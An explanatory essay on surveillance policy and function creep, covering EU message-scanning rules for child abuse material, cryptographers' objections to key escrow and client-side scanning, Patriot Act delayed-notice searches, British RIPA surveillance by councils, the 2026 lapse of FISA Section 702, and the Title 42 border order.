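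These minutes show that a second aim existed before any law had passed. Such an aim distinguishes absorption from drift, and it is usually hard to prove. If the EU had adopted the scanning and later extended it to drugs or terrorism, nobody could have called the extension an accident. But the aim was Europol's, and legislators never wrote it into the text. Europol replied that fighting child abuse was among its priorities, that it needed the right data to do so, and that its talks with the Commission were legitimate. An agency that investigates many crimes will naturally see many uses for a new source of evidence, which is a good reason for legislators to set the limits themselves.

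Thorn, an American non-profit that the actor Ashton Kutcher helped to found, had a different kind of second interest. Three reporters who investigated for nine months described Thorn as both a leading campaigner for the law and a developer and seller of scanning software, according to IJ4EU, a fund for cross-border journalism. Computer Weekly reports that Thorn wanted the EU to require every company offering digital communications to use AI classifiers, which Thorn makes. Computer Weekly also obtained emails in which Thorn and Europol discussed such tools. Europol says it has never considered an AI model from Thorn for its own use. Thorn says it complies with the law and does not comment on its dealings with particular agencies.

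In Bruce Yandle's terms, Thorn was both the Baptist and the bootlegger. The label is a little harsh, since a non-profit has no shareholders to enrich, and people who believe a tool saves children would naturally both build it and campaign for it. But they may also judge its errors too leniently, so legislators needed independent tests of the software.

### The case for scanning

Victims of child sexual abuse are often too young or too frightened to report it, and a photograph in a message may be the only evidence anyone outside the home sees. Reporting the image can lead the police to a child who is still being abused, and taking down an old image spares a survivor from knowing that strangers are passing it around. The problem is also growing. According to the Commission's figures in CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026), reports of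 newly created abuse material rose more than 200-fold in the past three years, partly because of AI, and reports of grooming rose twelvefold.

Supporters also have evidence of what happens when scanning stops. In December 2020 a change in European telecoms law brought messaging services under the privacy rules, and the exception for scanning arrived only the following summer. Emily Slifer, Thorn's policy director, reports in *April 3 could create a dangerous gap in child safety across Europe* (2026) that most companies took the legal risk and kept scanning, while a couple stopped. She says that during the gap of about seven months, files reported to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, fell by 58 per cent, or roughly 2.5 million.

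That is better evidence than defenders of most security measures can offer. They usually cite the size of the danger, whereas this figure shows an effect of the measure itself. But it counts files, and many files are copies of one picture, so nobody can convert it into a number of children. If a couple of companies could cause such a large fall, reports must depend heavily on a few large services. The figure also covers only messages that companies could already read, so it supports scanning those. It doesn't show whether scanning inside encrypted apps would work as well, since offenders might move to an app that refused to scan.

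Germany's federal police told Computer Weekly that 99,375 of the 205,728 reports they received from NCMEC in 2024, or 48.3 per cent, were not relevant under criminal law. Opponents reasonably take this to mean that tens of thousands of innocent people fell under suspicion. Supporters can also reasonably answer that the other 106,353 reports did concern possible crimes, which is a high yield for any police tip line.

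The best argument against a narrower system is that the police often need the scan to find a suspect in the first place, so a rule that lets them search only existing suspects' messages will miss offenders who have never come to anyone's attention. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, has pressed this point. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, reports that the Council does not want the number of detected images to fall below what voluntary scanning finds now. Murphy (2026), in *Ireland urged to push permanent EU online child sexual abuse detection rules*, reports that the Children's Rights Alliance in Ireland urged the government to use its turn in the Council's presidency to secure permanent rules, while balancing them against privacy.

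How well scanning works depends on what the software looks for. Suppose a service carries a billion pictures a day, of which a thousand show abuse. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags one innocent picture in a thousand will find 900 real cases and raise about a million false alarms. Fewer than one in a thousand of its alarms will be right, although it is 99.9 per cent accurate on innocent pictures. If a fingerprint tool, which looks for known images, wrongly flags only one picture in a billion, it will raise about one false alarm a day. These numbers are invented, but such differences are why people who accept a search for known images may oppose one for new images or grooming, and why both sides can cite experts. The Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection charity, has called the matching of known images effective and privacy-preserving. By 1 December 2026,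 594 researchers had signed a letter warning that tools for detecting abuse material and grooming are unreliable, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026).

### Retreat, lapse and revival

Parliament settled its position on the permanent law in 2023 and rejected any scanning of encrypted messages. National governments took two years longer. In 2025 Denmark, which held the Council's presidency, tried to revive mandatory detection, including in encrypted services. Several governments, including Germany's, objected, and Denmark dropped the plan that autumn. On 26 November 2025 the Council adopted a position with no mandatory detection. Companies would have to assess and reduce the risk that people use their services for abuse, and the temporary exception for voluntary scanning would become permanent.

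That exception was due to expire on 3 April 2026, and the Commission asked for two more years. On 11 March, Parliament offered a narrower extension to August 2027, but it and the Council could not agree. On 26 March, members rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The exception lapsed a week later, ending the legal basis for scanning private messages.

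Most observers thought the extension had failed. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, then encouraged national governments to send the text back for a second reading, where a proposal passes unless an absolute majority of all members, 360 votes in July, rejects or amends it. EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026) describes how the conservative group used an urgency procedure to skip the responsible committee and hold the vote at the last session before the summer break, when more than a hundred members were away. Members voted 314 to 276 to reject the text, but the motion failed because it fell short of 360. Amendments to limit scanning to suspects (322 to 255), exclude new images (345 to 237) and exclude grooming (346 to 254) failed for the same reason.

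Two amendments did reach the threshold. They excluded end-to-end encrypted messages from the law and ruled out client-side scanning as a way around the exclusion. The Commission and the Council accepted both. The revived exception took effect on 31 July 2026 and runs until 3 April 2028.

EDRi, an alliance of digital rights groups that campaigned against the law, considers the procedure a trick but counts the result as a victory, because more members present voted against general scanning than for it. It is right that the procedure gave every absent member the effect of a supporter. But the threshold is an ordinary part of European lawmaking, and a lead of 38 votes does not show what the whole Parliament thinks when 112 members did not vote and might have gone either way. Members agreed far more widely about encryption, since only the amendments protecting it passed under the harder rule.

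The lapse had also changed the argument. In March, supporters could only predict a gap. By July, companies had been without a legal basis for scanning for three months, and a temporary law looked like the quickest fix. An expiry date can therefore open a policy window for either side. Opponents had a chance to end the scanning when the law expired, and supporters could then cite the lapse as an emergency to justify bringing it back.

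### The permanent law in late 2026

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission met again on 29 September 2026 and agreed only on the tasks of the EU Centre. The Council now opposes mandatory scanning orders and wants companies to remain free to scan everyone's unencrypted messages. Parliament wants mandatory orders, but only if a judge approves each one and it targets particular people. A mandatory search of one suspect's messages would intrude on far fewer people than voluntary scanning of everyone's.

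The Irish presidency reported after the September talks that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's model for private messages (Alexandersson, 2026, *Chat Control 2*). Governments also disagreed with one another. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (anoni.net community, 2026) describes a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, according to which at least nine countries wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, while others wanted to allow only one or two of these. Spain's representative cited more than a thousand abuse videos that Spanish organizations had found on TikTok. But if outsiders could find these videos, they were probably public, and negotiators have had little trouble agreeing on searches of public material, so the example does not help decide what companies may do with private messages.

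The same cable shows that the presidency was considering bypassing Parliament's negotiators and approaching the leaders of its political groups. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that this alarmed Markéta Gregorová, the Greens' negotiator, and that the presidency denied having contacted the leaders.

By late November it seemed settled that the permanent law would leave encrypted messages alone. On 1 December the French news service Contexte published a leaked document in which the presidency proposed to drop the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports the German Bar Association's view that this could allow client-side scanning. Companies would not have to do it, but the Council's text also obliges them to reduce the risks on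 their services, which may make a voluntary measure hard to refuse.

National ambassadors discussed the mandate on 2 December, and the next negotiation is due on 8 December. The two sides have not yet agreed on the main points. If the negotiation fails, the temporary exception will continue until April 2028, so neither side has to concede to avoid another gap.

### How cryptographers answered

At the Senate hearing in July 2015, Senator Patrick Leahy quoted *Keys Under Doormats*, a report that a group of leading computer scientists had released the day before. Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and twelve others wrote it, and several of them had written against key escrow in the 1990s. The group accepted that the police had a real problem and asked what it would take to build the access that Comey wanted.

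"Keys Under Doormats" identified three problems with keeping spare keys to encrypted messages. Good messaging apps constantly create new keys and delete the old ones, so that a thief who breaks into a phone today can't unlock messages intercepted last month. A system with spare keys has to keep what the app would delete. It is also more complicated, and complicated security systems contain more mistakes, as Blaze had shown with the Clipper chip. Finally, whoever holds the keys becomes a target for criminals and foreign spies, because a single break-in would unlock everyone's messages. The report also raised the question of which governments would get access. A company that opens its messages to American police will get the same demand from China and Russia, and software can't be designed to work only for fair warrants.

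Client-side scanning was partly an attempt to escape these objections, since it needs no spare keys. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check pictures for known abuse images before uploading them to its cloud service. Most of the same cryptographers responded that October in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, arguing that scanning on the phone amounts to bulk interception, carried out on every device instead of in the network. Criminals could study the software and learn to evade it, or make innocent pictures that set it off. Users could not check which images' fingerprints were on the list, and a government could search for political images just by adding their fingerprints. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

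The technical objection lasted partly because it did not depend on which danger officials cited. Someone who argues that terrorism is rarer than people think needs a new argument when the subject changes to kidnapping or child abuse. A spare decryption key is equally easy to steal whatever the reason for making it, so cryptographers could give Comey in 2015 much the same answer they had given the Clinton administration. Because they argued that access would make people less safe, they also avoided weighing privacy against survival, a comparison that privacy usually loses. Officials had to compare two dangers instead and discuss how the measure would work.

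Events supported them. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretapping functions in a Greek telephone network to listen to the prime minister and about a hundred other people. In 2024, American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies, in some cases reaching the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The US government's cybersecurity agency then advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encryption.

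Cryptographers also had powerful allies, because Apple and other firms sell security, and banks and armies depend on it. Yandle's coalition can form against a rule as easily as for one, and companies' money probably did as much to stop escrow as mathematical arguments did. Meanwhile, the police found other ways to read encrypted messages. By 2021 European police had broken into two encrypted phone services popular with criminals, EncroChat and Sky ECC, and the FBI had secretly run a third, Anom. Europol copied the data from all three operations, including more than 60 million message exchanges from EncroChat. These operations weakened the claim that encryption leaves investigators helpless, though they also collected a great many messages and would not find an abuser who uses an ordinary app.

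Defenders of access have technical replies. In 2018 two officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that a company could silently add an officer to a suspect's conversation and leave the encryption untouched. Critics pointed out that the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, but this objection concerns trust more than mathematics. The objection has also not prevailed everywhere. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from new British users after the government secretly ordered it to provide access.

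The technical case against these proposals also weakens as they move away from keys. It is strong against escrow, where a stolen key would expose everyone. Against client-side scanning, much of it rests on a political prediction that governments will expand the list of material to scan for, and Europol's minutes are better evidence for that than any theorem. Against scanning messages that companies can already read, cryptographers can show that classifiers make mistakes, but they can't say that scanning breaks encryption, because those messages aren't encrypted against the company. Parliament allowed only this last kind of scanning to return in July 2026.

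## How powers granted against terrorism spread to other uses

Cryptographers who oppose scanning on phones predict that governments would extend it from child abuse to other material. This kind of spread is called function creep, and more than twenty years of records on American and British surveillance laws provide a way to test such predictions.

In the usual pattern of function creep, officials argue for a power by describing its gravest use, often terrorism. The drafters then make it available for every crime, partly because an investigator who finds a suspicious payment seldom knows at first whether it came from a terrorist or a drug dealer. Legislators give the power to many bodies, or to one body with many duties. Because terrorism cases are rare, those bodies use the power mostly in other cases.

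Powers granted against terrorism can spread to other uses without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose the federal agents in one city handle 5 terrorism cases and 2,000 drug cases a year. If they secretly search a suspect's home in 40 per cent of the terrorism cases and 5 per cent of the drug cases, they make 2 secret searches for terrorism and 100 for drugs. About 98 per cent of the secret searches concern drugs, even though agents are eight times as likely to use one in a terrorism case. A small share for terrorism therefore doesn't show that a power is useless against terrorists or that anyone has abused it. But legislators who pictured a bomb plot when they voted were mostly authorising searches for drugs, and they should have asked whether secret searches were worth having for that purpose.

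### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

American agents who search a house normally announce themselves and leave behind a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President Bush signed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, allows a federal judge to postpone this notice in searches for evidence of any federal crime. Agents can enter while the owner is out, take photographs and leave. The owner learns of the search weeks later and can't challenge it until then. Lawyers call this a delayed-notice search, or "sneak and peek". The agents still need a warrant based on probable cause, and the judge must also find that immediate notice could do harm, for example by prompting a suspect to flee or destroy evidence.

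The Justice Department counted 47 delayed-notice searches between September 2001 and April 2003. The federal courts recorded 3,970 warrants in 2010, 37 of them for terrorism, and 11,129 requests in 2013, 51 of them for terrorism. *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021), a briefing by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service, reports that judges were issuing close to 20,000 warrants a year by the 2020 fiscal year. Over 70 per cent were for drug cases, and agents used the warrants in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations. U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2022* lists 18,229 requests for the year to September 2022, of which judges refused 55.

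These figures don't form a consistent series, since some count requests and others count warrants. They also cover more than secret searches of houses. The Congressional Research Service notes that investigators have also used section 213 to identify the internet addresses of child pornography suspects and to find fugitives by using a device that imitates a phone mast. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that attaching a tracker to a suspect's car counts as a search, and a tracker is useless if the police must tell the driver about it. So part of the growth probably reflects warrants for methods that the police once used without asking a judge. Even so, terrorism didn't account for much more than 1 per cent of the total in any of these years.

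The fullest defence of the searches is the Department of Justice's *Delayed Notice Search Warrants* (2004), a report to Congress. The department argued that judges had allowed such searches for decades. The Supreme Court had accepted covert entry with a warrant in 1979, and three federal appeals courts had since considered delayed notice, two of them in drug cases. The department said that section 213 gave agents no new power and only replaced differing local rules with a national standard.

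The department was right that the practice was old, but it understated the change. One of those three courts, which covers California, had found a warrant constitutionally defective because it did not provide for prompt notice. That court and the one covering New York had also limited the first delay to seven days unless there was a special reason. Section 213 allowed any "reasonable period", which Congress later capped at 30 days, so agents in those states gained time. The third court had accepted a delay of 45 days, so the cap was stricter than the old rule for agents there.

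The department reported these uses openly, giving two examples under terrorism and five under drugs. In one drug case, agents followed a car from the Canadian border until the driver stopped at a restaurant. One agent drove the car away with a duplicate key while others scattered broken glass to make it look stolen. They found 30,000 ecstasy tablets, and because the smugglers did not suspect a search, the police could arrest more than 130 people later that month. Many voters would approve of that search, but it was unrelated to terrorism, the reason Congress was legislating in October 2001.

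Officials had wanted this power for drug cases before the attacks. A bill against methamphetamine contained a similar clause in 1999 and 2000, but opponents had it removed before the bill became law. Because officials then got the power in a law against terrorism, Section 213 is closer to absorption than to drift. The case for the power itself was respectable, and the objection is to how it passed. In July 2003, when members of the House of Representatives had time to consider these searches separately, they voted 309 to 118 to cut off money for them, but the Senate did not follow.

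Congress had set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire on 31 December 2005, but it exempted section 213 by name. In the covering letter to its report defending the section 213 searches, the department still asked members of Congress to ensure that the Act's "key tools" did not expire at the end of 2005. The deadline did affect the searches indirectly, because Congress tightened section 213 while renewing the other powers. Judges could no longer delay notice just to avoid holding up a trial, extensions were limited to 90 days unless the facts justified more, and the courts had to publish yearly figures. Most of what outsiders know about the searches comes from those figures.

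### British councils and the "anti-terror law"

In early 2008, council officials in Poole, on the south coast of England, spent about three weeks secretly watching Jenny Paton, her partner and their three children. They wanted to find out whether the family lived in the catchment area of a popular primary school, which it did. The council had authorised the operation under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, known as RIPA, and newspapers reported that it had used an anti-terror law to spy on parents.

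Other councils had used the Act against dog fouling and littering. In a 2010 report, the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch counted 8,575 operations by 372 councils over two years, or about one a month for each council. A 2009 Liberal Democrat survey of about 180 councils found that only about 9 per cent of operations had led to a prosecution, a caution or a fixed penalty. An operation can also be useful when it clears someone, as it did in Poole, though the council there could have visited the home first.

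Councils argued that most of their targets were nothing like the Paton family. Councils, rather than the police, investigate traders who cheat pensioners, firms that dump waste at the roadside, shops that sell alcohol to children and people who claim housing benefit they aren't owed. Councils can catch some of these offenders only by watching them, and residents complain when nobody does. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, accepted that some had gone too far, and in June 2008 its chairman wrote to council leaders urging them not to use the powers for trivial offences such as dog fouling.

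The label "anti-terror law" is wrong for RIPA, though it fits the Act named in headlines about the Landsbanki freeze. Parliament passed RIPA in July 2000, more than a year before the attacks on New York and Washington. Ministers needed it mainly because the Human Rights Act was about to come into force, and would allow public bodies to interfere with people's privacy only if a law set out when and how. Councils and the police had been following suspects for years without such a law. RIPA listed the grounds on which a body could authorise covert surveillance, including national security, public safety, public health, the collection of tax, and preventing or detecting crime. Terrorism was not a separate ground, and by 2008 councils could rely only on preventing or detecting crime or preventing disorder.

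Councils were already carrying out surveillance before RIPA regulated it, so they had not taken over a counterterrorism power. The Poole case came to light partly because RIPA's rules required a record. But the same law covered both phone tapping by the intelligence services and investigations of benefit fraud. A minister could defend it by talking about terrorism, and few people who accepted that argument would have thought of school admissions. The government also kept extending the Act's powers to more organisations. In 2002 it tried to let councils and many other bodies use the Act to obtain phone and internet records. It withdrew the plan after a public outcry and passed a narrower version the next year.

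Paton complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about covert surveillance. Poole council argued that a false school application might be a crime. In 2010 the tribunal ruled that the operation had no proper purpose under the Act and was neither necessary nor proportionate. The surveillance was therefore unlawful even under the original rules, but the Patons learned this only two years later, and only because the council had told them that they had been watched.

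Since November 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval to use these powers. They can authorise covert surveillance only for offences that carry at least six months in prison, with an exception for selling alcohol or tobacco to children. The limit on offences probably matters more than the magistrate, because it rules out minor offences such as dog fouling regardless of how readily magistrates give approval. American judges refused 0.3 per cent of requests for delayed notice in 2022, perhaps because agents bring only strong cases or because judges are reluctant to refuse. Councils recorded far fewer operations in the years after the change, though budget cuts may explain some of the fall. The figures also omit surveillance outside the Act, which councils can still carry out for lesser offences if they are willing to defend it in court without the Act's protection.

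### What expiry dates have done to surveillance laws

The limit on councils came twelve years after the Act, once a family had been through a tribunal and a new government had taken office. A sunset clause is supposed to make such a review happen sooner, because the power lapses unless its supporters win a new vote by a set date.

Sunset clauses have had mixed results in the United States. Of the sixteen Patriot Act powers due to expire at the end of 2005, Congress made fourteen permanent in early 2006. It set new expiry dates for the other two, including section 215, which let the government collect business records. The National Security Agency was secretly using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, and Congress extended the section several times before the public knew. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, revealed the programme in June 2013, and Congress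 ended the bulk collection two years later, when the law came up for renewal. The deadline gave the programme's opponents a chance to end it, but they needed Snowden's documents to know how section 215 was being used.

Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 after another failed renewal, but a saving clause kept the old power available for investigations that had begun before then. The Department of Justice's report on foreign intelligence surveillance in 2025 still has a category for applications under that clause. Two senators asked in June 2020 whether officials were also relying on secret claims of presidential power to continue the surveillance, and campaigners quoted by Common Dreams (2020) said in September that the question had not been answered.

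### Section 702 and its renewals

The largest test of a sunset clause so far concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed it in 2008 to give the government stronger tools against "international terrorism and other foreign threats", according to *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein* (2026), a statement to a Senate committee for the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute that campaigns for reform. Intelligence agencies can use it to make American phone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a court order for each person. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

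When an American writes to one of these targets, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search the stored messages for an American's name without a warrant. Reformers object mainly to these searches, because the government justifies collecting the messages by the target being a foreigner and then looks through them for Americans it could not have targeted. A coalition letter published by EPIC (2026), a privacy group, lists improper searches for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, for members of Congress and their staff, and for political commentators.

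The FBI counted 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a drop of 94 per cent. Overseers can therefore reverse function creep if they press an agency hard enough. But the 2025 figure was about a third higher than the year before. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has led the campaign for a warrant rule, told colleagues that searches in the category including politicians, activists and journalists had more than tripled in 2025. According to Wyden (2026), the FBI would not explain why.

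Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012 for five years and in 2018 for six, changing little each time. In 2024 opponents forced a shorter renewal of two years, and Congress wrote the FBI's internal rules for searches into law. The same bill also widened the range of companies that must cooperate and added information about drug trafficking to the foreign intelligence the government may collect. Because Congress can amend a law when renewing it, a sunset clause can help a power spread as well as restrain it.

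Supporters of Section 702 have better evidence for it than defenders of section 213 had for its use against terrorists. The Washington Times (2026) reports that intelligence agencies used Section 702 to stop a plot against the New York subway in 2009, and used it against a plan to attack a Taylor Swift concert in Austria in 2024. But some supporters exaggerate. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the statute was the reason there had been no attack on the scale of 11 September since 2001, although Congress did not pass it until 2008. Officials also often say that over 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on Section 702. That figure measures how much they use it, but not how much they would lose if they had to get a warrant before searching the collected data for an American.

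### Why Section 702 lapsed in June 2026

By the spring of 2026, Congress was passing one short extension after another because of the dispute over warrants. The House approved a three-year renewal in April, but it stalled in the Senate. Negotiators then made progress on a three-year deal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement, and leading Democrats on the intelligence committees said they had the votes for it.

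In early June, President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats who had supported the surveillance law for years refused to renew it while he was in line for the job. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed several alternatives, such as appointing the deputy director, but Trump rejected them. On 11 June the House voted 218 to 198 against a three-week extension. All but seven Democrats opposed it, along with 19 Republicans. In the Senate, Democrats blocked a similar extension, and the law expired at the end of the next day.

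Without a sunset clause, the quarrel over Pulte could not have affected Section 702, because Democrats would have needed a majority and the president's signature to repeal it. The dispute over privacy explains why the deadline fell in June 2026 and not years later. It also explains why 19 Republicans did not support the motion. With their support, the motion would have passed the House by 217 to 199 if it had needed only a simple majority, though it would still have had to pass the Senate. Congress never decided that the power was unnecessary or too broad. The law lapsed that week, when a deal was close, because of the appointment and the party conflict it set off.

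The conflict was still partly about function creep, because Democrats feared that Pulte would search the collected messages for material against the president's critics. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a strong supporter of the law, compared giving him access to putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old boy". Members who had accepted internal FBI rules as a sufficient safeguard realized they had been relying on the good character of whoever ran the agencies. Most of these Democrats asked for a different director, although the problem they had identified was an argument for a warrant requirement, which would bind officials of either party.

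Trump then announced on 17 June that he would not approve a renewal unless Congress also passed the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter identification and elections (Roll Call, *Where has all the FISA fire gone?*, 2026). He was trying to use a security law to pass an unrelated measure, but he bargained openly and did not claim that voter identification would help catch terrorists.

### Why the collection continued

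The lapse of Section 702 did not end the surveillance. Each year the government submits its procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a secret court that can approve them for up to twelve months. The court last did so in March 2026, according to members of Congress and their aides. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the transition rules in the 2008 law keep any existing order in force until it expires, even if Section 702 is no longer in effect. The Brennan Center calculates that the collection can continue until 17 March 2027. The European exception for scanning messages had no such transition rules when it lapsed in April.

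Some members doubted that companies would keep cooperating. Warner said that phone and internet companies had told Congress in 2024 that they would stop without the statute's legal protection. The transition rules address most of this worry because they preserve that protection for existing orders. In 2008 the surveillance court ruled that orders remained in force after an earlier law with similar wording expired. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day, according to *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed — now what?* (2026), an NPR report published by Michigan Public. By mid-July nobody had tested the 2026 lapse in court.

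Before the vote, leaders of both parties had described the deadline as critical. Himes said that even a couple of days without the power would be a huge risk, and Johnson prayed aloud that no calamity would follow. Glenn Gerstell, formerly the top lawyer at the National Security Agency, said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", but that it was irresponsible to accept any risk Congress could so easily remove. Goitein, who wants reform, thought the danger was limited. By July Congress had turned to other business, and one Republican told Roll Call that the programme was "sort of dark, it's not really dark".

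Letting surveillance continue for a time after a law expires makes a sunset clause safer, because legislators can let the law lapse without agencies suddenly losing intelligence. It also weakens the pressure the clause is meant to create, since supporters can wait for a better time to renew the power. Because surveillance under Section 702 didn't stop during the lapse, neither side has gained any evidence about what the country would lose without it.

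### The renewal effort after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take their seats in January. Some supporters of the surveillance law want to renew it before then. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names Himes and Warner among them. Five months earlier, both had refused to renew it under Pulte. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress extended the law for four months in the same way in December 2023.

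Himes said in an interview that Congress should act now because "it's going to be a very different 702" if members wait until next year (quoted in Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). He therefore expects the new Congress to demand more privacy protection and hopes to settle the matter first. Wyden, who expects the same, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

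The heads of the intelligence community, the Justice Department and the CIA have written to Congress that delay endangers the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad. That is hard to reconcile with a court approval that runs until March, unless companies stop cooperating first. The officials' better argument is that the new Congress will have only about ten weeks before the approval expires, and the last one failed to agree in a much longer time. Waiting would therefore create some risk of a real gap, but Congress could remove that risk with an extension of a few months, during which the new members could debate the warrant rule.

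Demand Progress, a campaign group, and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders on 12 November to keep the renewal of Section 702 out of the defence bill. In its statement, *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026), Demand Progress objects to "slipping" surveillance powers into a law that members can't realistically reject. The complaint is fair even if one supports Section 702. A sunset clause is useful because it forces a separate vote on one power, whereas a member who votes on a defence bill is mostly voting on soldiers' pay and weapons. As of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal.

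If Congress passes nothing by March, the government will have to apply to the court separately for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could hardly do that for 350,000 people, so most of the collection would have to stop or move to another legal basis. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Cotton and Grassley, had already asked the administration to identify other lawful methods and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap, which would not require a vote in Congress.

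## Biosecurity: from stopping disease to excluding people and goods

American agents gained the power to conduct secret searches through an anti-terrorism law, then used it mostly in drug cases. A health power can also change its target, shifting from a disease to the people or goods that supposedly carry it. Officials often have to act on carriers because they can't see the infection itself. They rely on signs that it may be present, such as a traveller's recent route or the orchard an apple came from. This becomes a problem when the sign has little connection to the disease and mainly singles out people or goods the government already wanted to keep out.

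Farmers, vets and border officials use "biosecurity" to mean keeping out pests and diseases, as when New Zealand inspects luggage for fruit. Scientists and defence officials use it to mean preventing dangerous pathogens from escaping laboratories or reaching people who would misuse them.

### The border order of March 2020

Section 362 of the US Public Health Service Act lets the government stop people from entering the country if there is a serious danger that they will bring in a disease from abroad. On 20 March 2020 Robert Redfield, the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), signed an order under this section covering the land borders with Mexico and Canada. The order became known as Title 42, after the part of the US Code that contains the power. Migrants who reach American soil can normally ask for asylum, but under the order agents sent most people back without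 hearing their claims, often within hours.

The CDC's *Notice of Order Under Sections 362 and 365* (2020) based its health argument on crowding in border stations. Migrants without papers spent hours or days close together there, with no space for quarantine. Test results took three to four days, and there was no vaccine. An outbreak could infect border agents and then fill the small hospitals nearby. The argument was plausible in March 2020. The head of the border agency later said that ten of its employees had died after catching the virus.

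The order exempted US citizens, green card holders and their spouses and children, as well as foreigners who arrived at an official crossing with valid travel documents. The CDC's reason for exempting people with papers was that they pass through quickly, while people without them wait in crowded rooms. That explains the exemption if the concern is infection in border stations. But the CDC also argued that migrants would carry the disease into the interior, and immigration status is a poor guide to who is infected. The order cited 424 confirmed cases in Canada and more than 4,226 in the United States, about 11 and 13 per million people, though neither country had tested many. Anne Schuchat, then the CDC's deputy director, later said that Covid had been far more widespread in the United States than across its southern border, according to The Hill's *Trump CDC official*. She thought most of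 the evidence at the time did not support the order.

### A proposal in search of a disease

Stephen Miller, President Trump's chief adviser on immigration, had wanted to use this power for years. The Independent's *Trump aide tried to use disease to close borders before coronavirus outbreak*, a *New York Times* story from May 2020, describes a list of about 50 ideas for reducing immigration that Miller drew up in the administration's first six months. He had searched the whole federal code for provisions that might help, and an official said the list included emergency health powers. In 2018 he looked for evidence that migrant caravans carried illnesses. In 2019 he proposed using the health powers when mumps spread through detention centres in six states, and again when flu reached Border Patrol stations. Cabinet secretaries and lawyers told him that neither outbreak was serious enough to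 meet the legal requirements.

The border agency's acting head, Mark Morgan, said in 2020 that the order was "not about immigration", but a senior official confirmed details of the earlier discussions to the newspaper. The pandemic was serious enough to give Miller the opportunity he had lacked.

The scientists whose warnings made the order possible did not want it. Martin Cetron, who ran the CDC's migration and quarantine division, refused to support it, according to *VP Pence ordered borders closed after CDC experts refused*, an Associated Press report published by WHYY in October 2020. Two former health officials told the reporters that Vice President Mike Pence then called CDC director Robert Redfield and told him to use the power anyway. Pence's spokeswoman called this false. A lawyer at the health department wrote the order, Redfield signed it, and Trump announced that the CDC had "decided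 to exercise its authority".

Most of the sources in that report were anonymous, but Cetron later confirmed important parts of it on the record. He told the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House committee then controlled by Democrats, that his team had not drafted the order and that it was "handed to us". He recalled Miller speaking on calls about it and said he had excused himself from the work. He also told the committee that the order unfairly stigmatized migrants as spreaders of the disease, according to AllSides' *Top CDC scientist said COVID-era health policy used to expel migrants* (2022). The committee's Democrats had an interest in embarrassing Trump, but Cetron was a career official, and his complaint applied equally to President Biden, who kept the order.

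### Expulsions under Trump and Biden

By October 2020 agents had expelled nearly 150,000 people, including at least 8,800 children who had arrived without a parent. The government held some of these children in hotels, sometimes for weeks, before expelling them. These stays are hard to reconcile with an order meant to keep people from spending hours together in border stations.

The total reached about 2.8 million expulsions, most of them under Biden. The number of people expelled was smaller, because expulsion carried no legal penalty and many migrants tried again. For disease control, this was a serious flaw, since each new attempt brought migrants into contact with border agents again. Biden's officials exempted children travelling alone, and in March 2022 they told border officers to consider exempting Ukrainians fleeing the Russian invasion. Both exemptions were humane, but neither group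 was less likely to be infected than other migrants.

In the same month, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could expel people under the order, but not to places where they would face persecution or torture (Justia's *Huisha-Huisha v. Mayorkas* (2022)). The court did not decide whether the order was reasonable, but Judge Justin Walker, writing for a panel with two Trump appointees, said "it's far from clear that the CDC's order serves any purpose" now that there were vaccines and tests (Mother Jones' *A Court Just Struck Down a Key Part* (2022)).

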